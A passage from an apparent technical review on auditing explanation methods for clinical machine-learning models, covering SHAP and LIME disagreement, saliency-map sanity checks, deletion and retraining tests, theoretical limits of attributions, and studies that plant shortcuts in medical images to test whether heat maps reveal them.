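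Clinical studies from 2026 found very different levels of agreement between explanation methods. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compared SHAP and LIME on five types of model, and the two methods shared between one and four of their top five inputs. Agreement was best for the random forest, averaging 4.0 shared inputs, and worst for logistic regression, averaging 2.5, although logistic regression is a much simpler model. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11. Permutation importance shuffles one input among patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses, which is a different quantity from a SHAP value or a LIME coefficient.

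Sarpong and Commey argue that methods disagree in a meaningful sense only if they are trying to measure the same thing. They recommend four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units of input, such as whole laboratory values or the same image patches.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's sampling error by comparing it with a run that uses many more samples.
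4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps don't account for it.

By this standard, if SHAP and permutation importance have a low correlation, a paper can't present one as a substitute for the other. The low correlation doesn't indicate that either is faulty.

Agreement between methods is also easy to overinterpret. *XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing explanations, concludes that agreement makes it less likely that a result is an artifact of one technique, but doesn't prove that the relationship the model learned is correct or causal. That is more defensible than the conclusion in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, where SHAP and LIME had the same top three inputs (the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age). The paper calls them "indisputably the core predictors, independent of explanation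 methodology". Agreement between related methods is weaker evidence against an artifact, because the same problem can affect both. For example, unrealistic artificial records can distort the results of both KernelSHAP and LIME.

Heat maps raise the same problem. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared five kinds of heat map for three networks that detect breast-cancer metastases in small patches of tissue. It measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that both maps mark, divided by the sum of their areas. Average scores ranged from 0.52, for Grad-CAM and a version of LIME that uses square patches, to 0.71, for Grad-CAM++ and an averaged version of LIME.

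da Silva takes the higher scores as a sign that the shared regions really matter to the networks, and proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two of the best-matched methods mark. But the scores need a chance level for comparison. Two maps that each mark a random half of a patch have an expected overlap of a quarter of the patch, which gives a Dice coefficient of about 0.5. An auditor should therefore report how much of the image each map covers along with the overlap.

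### What more samples can fix

Averaging divides random noise by the square root of the number of runs. Five runs cut it by a factor of about 2.2, and a tenfold reduction takes 100 runs. In the sepsis example, creatinine led heart rate by 0.1 points in the first run. If each value has a standard deviation of 0.2 points between independent runs, it would take about 32 runs for a true gap of that size to be twice its standard error. Such a small gap has little clinical meaning, so it makes more sense to report the two inputs as tied. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting each input's median value, its range of ranks and how often it reached the top three.

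Averaging explanations doesn't remove variation that comes from the model. The average of explanations from five retrained models may not describe any of them, including the one in use. Averaging SHAP values with LIME coefficients is worse, because they are in different units.

Taking more samples doesn't correct a consistent error. Condensing the background data with k-means made SHAP's reruns agree closely in Hwang and colleagues' tests, but it also changes what SHAP estimates. For a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, 89% of the k-means explanations had a different top three features from the explanation obtained with the full background, compared with 6% for random background rows. LIME can be just as consistently wrong. When a linear model's input falls in the middle of five equal bins, LIME gives it a coefficient near zero, and a thousand runs would not correct this.

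## Checking that the explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is harder to check than stability because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against, except when researchers have planted a shortcut themselves. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which inputs mattered to the model would not need to estimate their importance. The usual tests are therefore indirect and involve damaging the model or its inputs, then checking whether the explanation or the output changes as it should.

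### Randomising the model's weights

The weights of a neural network hold everything it learned in training, so a faithful heat map should change when someone destroys them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Draw the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and redraw the map.
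3. Do the same to the layer before it, and so on down to the first layer.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. The maps that stayed the same looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any model, so a crisp outline of the heart and ribs can come from the X-ray alone.

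The Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers had random weights, because the method multiplies gradients by the image. But the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the last layers were randomized. An auditor who judged these maps by eye, or compared only absolute values, would have missed the change.

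Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. If a map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, it can't be showing how scans relate to diagnoses. This version of the test requires the training data, which a developer has but an outside auditor seldom does.

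Passing either test shows only that the map depends on what the network learned. A map that highlighted a different arbitrary area whenever the weights changed would also pass. Failing is inconclusive too, because the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

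Researchers still use the weight test as a minimum requirement. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, Valerio and Ticona (2026) used it to confirm that their maps depended on the model. They also shrank each photograph to sixteen coloured blocks, too coarse to show a blister, and a simple classifier given only these blocks still recognised two-thirds of the foot-and-mouth cases. A map can pass the weight test even when the model has mostly learned differences in how the photographs were taken.

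### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes inputs from most to least important, as ranked by the explanation, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and adds the real pixels back in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko set out both tests in *RISE* (2018) and summarised each by the area under its score curve.

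Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.90, and an auditor blacks out a fifth of the image at a time:

| Share of image blacked out | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, heat map's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score, random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The area under each curve is the sum of five strips, each 0.2 wide and as high as the average of the scores at its two ends. This gives 0.14 + 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.265 for the heat map and 0.515 for the random order. The regions highlighted in the heat map therefore matter more to the model than randomly chosen ones, at least when the auditor removes regions by painting them black.

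The area under a deletion curve has no simple meaning unless it is compared with the curve for random deletion. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. That is exact if the score stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. But the area is also 0.27 if the score starts at 0.54 and falls in a straight line, reaching 0 only when every pixel has been removed.

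The biggest problem with deletion is that it creates images unlike those the model was trained on. A classifier might rely on a cloudy patch in the lung, but its score might also collapse whenever black squares break up the outline of the chest. A map that marks the outline will then get an excellent deletion score, even though the classifier relies on the patch when the image is intact. The curve doesn't show whether the score fell because deletion removed evidence the classifier uses or because the black squares disrupted the image.

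Deleting inputs from patient records causes the same problem. No living patient has a potassium of zero, and a model may treat that value as dangerously low potassium, so "deleting" the input by setting it to zero raises the predicted risk. Filling in the average is less extreme but, like SHAP's way of filling gaps, can produce contradictory records. It also makes an input that was already average look unimportant, which is why hypotension got zero credit in the sepsis example. A test that fills gaps with averages will also tend to favour an explanation method that does the same.

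Results from Kowsar and colleagues show that insertion and deletion curves can rank the same method very differently. For a ResNet-50 network on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM was the best of 11 methods on insertion (0.630) and the worst on deletion (0.165, where lower is better). On small breast images, it was the best on deletion (0.411) and the worst on insertion (0.474). Six of the other methods had deletion areas above 0.9 on the breast images. The network's score for its original answer must have stayed high even when most of the image was gone, so the score for a nearly blank image dominated the test. An auditor should look at the whole curve, including the score for the fully deleted image, and repeat the test with a second kind of fill.

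### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues measured how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliar images. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived the deletion, and the first network failed because it had not been trained on such images.

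To address this, they used each explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked share with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They trained five networks at each level of removal and compared the results with those from removing pixels at random. Removing the pixels ranked highest by a good method should leave less information than random removal, so accuracy should fall further.

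By this measure, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking, and usually worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, beat it by a wide margin.

But retraining means the test is run on a different model from the one being audited. In the earlier kidney example, the model uses the creatinine flag and ignores the eGFR flag, although the two always agree. A faithful explanation therefore identifies creatinine as important. If that flag is removed from every record and the model is retrained, the new model will use eGFR and be just as accurate, which makes the faithful explanation look wrong.

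An explanation can also score well on RemOve-And-Retrain without containing any information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a simple example in which the label always equals the first of two inputs, and the explanation names that input regardless of what the model does. This explanation gets the best possible score because removing the first input removes all information about the label.

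The shape of the removed area affects accuracy on real images too. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph without using the model to choose which pixels to remove. A retrained network was 71% accurate when the removed pixels were randomly scattered, but 28% accurate when they formed one random rectangle. They then blurred the maps from various explanation methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects, so those methods may have scored well partly because of the shape of the area they removed.

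A good result after retraining therefore shows that the removed inputs held information about the label that the remaining inputs could not replace. This is useful for studying a dataset. Valerio and Ticona, for example, removed the lesions from their cattle photographs and retrained their classifiers to see how much of the performance remained. For a hospital auditing one finished model, retraining gives weak evidence about that model's explanations and requires many rounds of training.

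### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency on hospital records

Studies of patient records often use two simpler measures, which need one cut instead of a whole curve:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top-ranked inputs)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top-ranked inputs)

Suppose a model predicts that a patient's risk of death is 0.80. The prediction falls to 0.35 without the top-ranked inputs and to 0.70 with only those inputs. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.45, and sufficiency is the second, 0.10. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency suggest that the explanation is faithful, because removing the top-ranked inputs changes the prediction a lot and keeping only those inputs changes it little.

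Good scores on both measures show that the top group as a whole matters to the model, at least on the altered records. They don't test the size or sign of each input's credit, because reshuffling the credit values within the group leaves both scores unchanged. Duplicated evidence distorts comprehensiveness as it does occlusion, because removing one of two interchangeable inputs leaves the prediction unchanged. A record that keeps only its top inputs is also even less like a real patient's than one missing a few inputs.

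In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these measures on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They trained three networks on diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time. StageNet is a recurrent network, which reads a patient's history in order, StageAttn adds an attention layer to StageNet, and the third network is a transformer. Each network had three tasks: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

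They compared six explanation methods with a random ranking on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples. Three were KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. The others were DeepLIFT, which tracks differences from a baseline layer by layer; GIM, which adjusts gradients for the way attention layers compensate for one another; and Chefer's method, which weights attention maps by gradients and so works only on the six combinations that have attention. The overall score was comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which would be 0.405 for the patient above.

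| Method | Beat the random ranking | Beat SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | – |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Fan and colleagues found that LIME did worse than a random ranking in three of nine combinations. They also estimated that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and Chefer's method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. Fan and colleagues recommend against using SHAP or LIME on deep clinical models.

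The advice is sound for a hospital that wants an explanation beside every prediction, but too broad for an audit. At the estimated speeds, SHAP would take a little over two hours to process 1,000 patients, and LIME would take under half an hour. SHAP also beat the random ranking every time. The case against it is therefore that better methods exist, but an auditor who can only send records to a vendor's model can't use them.

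The case against LIME is stronger, but sampling noise may explain some of its losses, because the study used only 200 altered copies per sample, while the Python package defaults to 5,000 for tables. The table also shows wins without their margins, and one of the nine combinations used a poorly trained transformer that predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy, against about 58% for the other two networks. The study did not test TreeSHAP, which is fast, so these results don't apply to it. For a deep network on patient records, an auditor with full access should start with Integrated Gradients, or with Chefer's method if the network has attention layers, and run KernelSHAP on a subset of the records for comparison.

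### What attributions can't reveal even when they are exact

The tests so far check whether one explanation matches one model. Mathematicians have studied the more general question of what a reader can conclude about a model's behavior from perfectly computed attributions.

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues treats the reader as running a diagnostic test. The reader sees an attribution and must decide between two accounts of the model's behaviour near a patient, for example that the score rises with potassium or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity have their usual medical meanings, except that each takes its worst value over all the models that fit the account. The theorem states that for any rule the reader might use,

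specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss does equally well. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The attributions are complete and linear, as those of SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. LIME and the plain gradient fall outside the theorem.
- The class of possible models is rich. It must include models that behave in any chosen way near the patient and follow simple, piecewise straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.
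- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the background data lie outside the range in question.

A model with potassium as its only input shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires the SHAP value for potassium to equal the patient's predicted risk minus the average risk. Suppose two models both predict a 10% risk for a patient with a potassium of 4.0, and both average 6% over the background data. Potassium then gets a SHAP value of plus four percentage points in both models, even if risk rises with potassium near 4.0 in one and falls in the other. Conversely, changing a model's predictions only for patients whose potassium is far from 4.0 could raise the average to 14%, which would change this patient's SHAP value from plus four to minus four.

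An auditor can't tell from a SHAP value alone whether changing a feature would raise the model's output, lower it or leave it the same, however small the change. The plain gradient does show this for a small enough change, because it depends only on how the model behaves immediately around that patient's input values.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. For a simple family of functions of one input, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and shifted single inputs by up to 10% of their range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, both at predicting which direction would raise the output and at finding the inputs that the output was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of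 the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

This result is compatible with the MIMIC-IV study, in which SHAP beat a random ranking nine times out of nine, because the two studies tested different changes to the inputs. Fan and colleagues removed inputs altogether, which is close to the comparison SHAP makes between a patient and the background. Bilodeau and colleagues changed one input slightly. SHAP can be a fair guide to the effect of removing inputs and still be a poor guide to the effect of a small change, such as slightly lowering a patient's potassium.

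*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weaker standard, under which an explanation is informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other patients that the prediction alone left open. Which patterns it rules out depends on what the reader already knows about the kind of model.

Interventional SHAP fails even this test if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for a patient depend only on the model's average output and its output for records that share at least one exact value with that patient. A deep enough tree can isolate such records in tiny leaves, and the outputs of those leaves can be set to produce any SHAP values without changing the predictions for any finite list of other patients. Collecting explanations for any number of patients doesn't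 help. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth.

That limit is less reassuring than it seems. A model of 500 boosted trees with six levels each is equivalent to a single tree of at most 3,000 levels, so the positive result covers it. But the proof relies on having more patients than the tree can have leaves, and a tree of 3,000 levels could have more leaves than there will ever be patients. The theorem also doesn't measure how much an informative explanation reveals. Günther and colleagues still regard explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data and finding bugs, but they object to relying on them in high-risk decisions, where people expect to draw firm conclusions.

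### Simpler models and narrower questions

Both results depend on the model being complicated, so one option is to use a simpler model. In a linear model, the reader can tell the direction of every effect from the SHAP values once they know whether the patient's value for each input is above or below average. An additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, and an input's interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height. Plotting these SHAP values for many patients traces out the curve. But Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is still uninformative for additive models if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. The reader also has to know that the curves are reasonably smooth or have few steps.

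*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can't capture some very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing to groups of inputs instead, which is similar to the earlier advice to add together the attributions for creatinine and eGFR.

If the model has to be complex, its developer can state how far each explanation can be trusted. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose attaching a card with this information to each explanation. From their card for a refused loan, the applicant learns that the advice to save more still holds if savings rise further, but may fail after a change of job. A card for SHAP shows how much the values vary and whether they relate to the prediction at all. They can relate to it only if the inputs don't interact strongly.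 An auditor also needs access to the deployed model itself, because someone can build a model so that its explanations mislead.

With that access, the auditor can often skip the attribution and test a narrow question about the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many model runs this takes for a watermark of ten pixels. In their example, the auditor tests whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 random changes would detect more than 90% of the models that respond this much, with no false alarms. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so by the same formula five changes are enough for a single input. Even 20,000 runs is about a tenth of what KernelSHAP needs by default to explain one patient with 20 inputs and 100 background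 records.

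## Testing whether the tools can reveal a shortcut

An auditor has to suspect that a model relies on a watermark before testing for it directly. Many people use explanation methods in the hope that a heat map will reveal shortcuts they hadn't suspected. They are encouraged by several well-known shortcuts in medical images, but much of the decisive evidence in those cases came from other tests.

### The cases that made the tools' reputation

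In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled images. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case is ranked above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

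The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 in Indiana. Part of its apparent skill therefore seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than the other, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

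Heat maps played a small part in this. Zech and colleagues drew them for the network that recognised hospitals, to illustrate the influence of features such as the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The maps suggest how a network could recognise a hospital, but they don't show what the pneumonia network used. Delzer and Bender (2026) are less careful in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, where they write that the pneumonia model relied on hospital markers rather than the disease in the lungs. But the network had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, so it must also have used something that works at other hospitals, which may well include signs of disease.

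Heat maps contributed more to the COVID-19 case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built classifiers the same way several research groups had. The 408 positive X-rays came from a collection of published figures and web images, and the 112,120 negative ones came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. On X-rays from Spain, the classifiers lost half their predictive performance, which was already a strong sign of shortcuts.

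The saliency maps then pointed to possible shortcuts. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted side markers, and also arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues next trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It altered the lungs, but also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. Finally, they confirmed the role of the markers by swapping them between images. The maps were useful, but the researchers also knew what to look for, because they knew that the two sources differed and earlier work had reported that pneumonia models could use text on X-rays.

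In the third case, Winkler and others (2019) reported an association between surgical skin markings and the diagnostic performance of a melanoma classifier. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of a visible shortcut. Such an association comes from measuring the classifier's performance, so a reader can accept it without trusting any heat map.

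Without such follow-up, a heat map can't establish whether a model relies on a shortcut. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* presents maps for correct positive predictions on X-rays from Leeds. They highlight the lower lungs, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which the study describes only as "possibly" shortcuts.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

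Famous cases can't show how often explanations miss a shortcut, because nobody can count the shortcuts that stayed hidden. A planted-shortcut test gets around this by putting a known cue into the training data:

1. Add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to every training image of one class.
2. Train one network on the altered images and another on the originals.
3. Confirm that the first network relies on the cue and the second does not.
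4. Draw explanations for both networks and see whether they reveal the difference.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, carried out the most direct test of this kind on medical images. For the third step they defined a spurious score. Take images that lack the cue and that the network assigns to any class other than the cue's class, j. Then

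spurious score = share of these images that the network assigns to class j once the cue is added.

Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to the older age groups. If adding the tag moves 180 of them to the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study. Networks that rely on a cue only partly, as the COVID-19 classifiers seem to have done, fall between the two groups. The results therefore apply to extreme cases, and partial reliance may be harder to detect.

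The study used 12,282 hand X-rays for training, sorted into five stages from infancy to after puberty, 5,778 knee X-rays graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and photographs of dogs. The three cues were a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The heat maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM, although Integrated Gradients is closely related to SHAP.

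They compared maps by structural similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The three main measures were:

- Known-cue detection: how closely the shortcut model's map of a tagged image matches an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern: how closely the two models' maps of the same untagged image match. A high value is bad, because the shortcut model's map then looks normal.
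- False alarm: how closely the two models' maps of the same tagged image match. A high value is bad, because a reader might then suspect the normal model too.

For the tag, the results on hand and knee X-rays were:

| Method | Known-cue detection (hand / knee) | Cause for concern (hand / knee) | False alarm (hand / knee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.46 |
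| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.33 | 0.55 / 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.45 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.69 |

When the tag was in the image, the maps marked it, more clearly on hands than on knees. Guided Backpropagation scored best, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores. The weight-randomisation test showed that it tends to outline sharp edges, which would make it mark printed letters in either model.

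Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely the normal and shortcut models' maps of tagged images matched the ideal map for a shortcut. With SmoothGrad on knees, the normal model scored 0.48 and the shortcut model 0.49. The largest gap between the two models on X-rays was 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands. A bright patch on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on the tag. Some of the normal model's bright patches may still be faithful, because the spurious score counts only changes of class, and a tag could shift the model's output without changing the class.

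The blur was much harder to detect. Even when it was present, known-cue detection on X-rays ranged from 0.13 to 0.31. At best, a heat map could have marked the background, not the blurring.

### Do the clean-image scores support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods do not reveal a shortcut when the reader doesn't know about it and sees only images without the cue. They base this partly on the cause-for-concern scores. But three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.39 on X-rays, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the shortcut model's maps did look different from the normal model's. By the paper's stated test, only Guided Backpropagation clearly failed.

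The conclusion may still be right, because an auditor needs both maps to see a difference between them. A hospital auditing a vendor's classifier has one model and no normal version to compare it with. Its auditor sees a map of an untagged hand with some heat on the bones and some elsewhere, and has to decide whether that looks wrong.

Two normal models trained with different random seeds could also produce dissimilar maps, so the difference may not come from the shortcut. To interpret a score of 0.37, we would need to know how similar two normal models' maps typically are on the same images. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind but don't report that comparison.

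Clean images are also unlikely to reveal much, because a faithful map can't mark a tag that is absent, and the model has to base its output on whatever else is there. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise explaining images that contain the suspected cue, and explaining the score for the class associated with it. Both steps require the auditor to have a cue in mind.

Their study of 200 people is better evidence for the conclusion. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers, not medical ones, and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and gave the others no warning.

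Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw only the predictions. Others saw the output of one of two different kinds of tool. Concept activation measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
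|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made participants who had not been warned about shortcuts somewhat less willing to recommend the shortcut model, so the maps helped a little. But their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would be unlikely to reject a model on that basis. Warning participants about shortcuts did not lower the SmoothGrad rating further. Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation tended to reject the shortcut model.

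Concept activation has a similar limitation, because the user has to choose the concept. On the hand X-rays, it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the shortcut model looked like the normal one.

### The reply: the information may be there

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to both the measures and the conclusion. They made artificial heat maps for a simple task, some ideal explanations and others pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on known-cue detection and 0.991 on cause for concern, while the noise scored 0.965 and 0.996. In this setting, structural similarity could barely distinguish ideal explanations from noise. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had found almost no similarity between random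 images, so the same score evidently means different things in different set-ups.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a measure, the explainer divergence score, that doesn't depend on how similar two maps look. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. They then trained a classifier on maps from 70 of each to identify which kind of model a map came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from the other 60 models. A score of 0.5 means the maps contain no information the classifier could use.

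On images of simple shapes, heat maps scored 0.80 when the cue was a small square, 0.83 when it was a stripe and 0.72 when it was noise spread over the whole image. On images without the cue, they scored between 0.84 and 0.90 if the image came from the class that the cue accompanied in training, and between 0.59 and 0.69 if it came from another class. A shortcut can therefore leave traces in the heat map of an image that lacks the cue, at least when the images are very simple.

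That doesn't help an auditor much, because the classifier learned from the labelled maps of 140 networks, half of which had the cue it then had to detect. An auditor usually has one network and no labels. Cardozo and colleagues also conclude that people often can't see the information, so the two papers are compatible. A heat map may contain evidence of a shortcut that a person can't use without knowing the cue.

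### Searching many maps at once

A program that compares thousands of maps might pick up patterns that people miss in single ones. Lapuschkin and others introduced an early method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), in 2019. As Delzer and Bender explain, it computes a heat map for every image, measures how similar the maps are and sorts them into clusters. A person then looks for what the maps in each cluster have in common. In one demonstration, half the images of the digit zero were red and everything else was white. The maps formed two clusters, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

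SpRAy does not require anyone to name the cue in advance, so it could help find unexpected ones. Delzer and Bender tested it under harder conditions, on five image datasets that included breast-cancer tissue and ovarian follicles. Most of their training sets had 800 images, and a group that broke the link between the cue and the class could have as few as eight. They found that SpRAy struggled with complex cues and with such severe imbalance. One likely reason is that nearly all the maps look alike when nearly every image in a class carries the cue, so no separate cluster stands out.

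Two newer methods look for a shortcut linked to a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex. The first is OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues presented in 2025. It compares three networks:

- the model under audit;
- a reference model for the same diagnosis, trained on data balanced for the attribute;
- a model trained to predict the attribute itself.

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test images. It then calculates a partial correlation, which measures how closely the audited model's ranking matches the attribute model's after removing the similarity that the reference model explains. A value near 1 suggests that the audited model uses the regions where sex is visible, for reasons that the diagnosis doesn't account for.

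To test this, Achara and colleagues trained models to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on 10,000 chest X-rays. All but 25 of the images of women showed an effusion, and all but 25 of the images of men did not. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as they added exceptions. In a similar test using Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain MRI, the partial correlation was 0.89.

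These are strong results for a shortcut that radiologists can't easily see. But the method needs the sex of every patient, and an auditor with that information can find the problem without heat maps by measuring accuracy for each combination of sex and diagnosis. On a test set with equal numbers in each combination, one of the chest models was right for only 26% of the group with the lowest accuracy. OSCAR also indicates where in the image the shortcut might be, but for the chest X-rays the location was vague because the relevant regions were spread widely.

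OSCAR also averages over the whole dataset, so it can miss a cue that affects only some patients. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, addressed this by making the comparison for each image and then sorting the results into eight recurring patterns. They tested it on five datasets. Three were medical, and in each the researchers tied the diagnosis to an irrelevant attribute:

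| Images | Diagnosis | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Pleural effusion | Sex |
| Lymph-node tissue | Breast-cancer tumour | Medical centre |
| Skin photographs | Melanoma | Source collection |

On the chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns were concentrated around the shadow of the breast or below the lungs, while the patterns linked to the diagnosis highlighted the lungs. An auditor could make sense of this difference. The researchers also used the patterns to pick the riskiest fifth of new images, which contained much more than a fifth of the model's mistakes.

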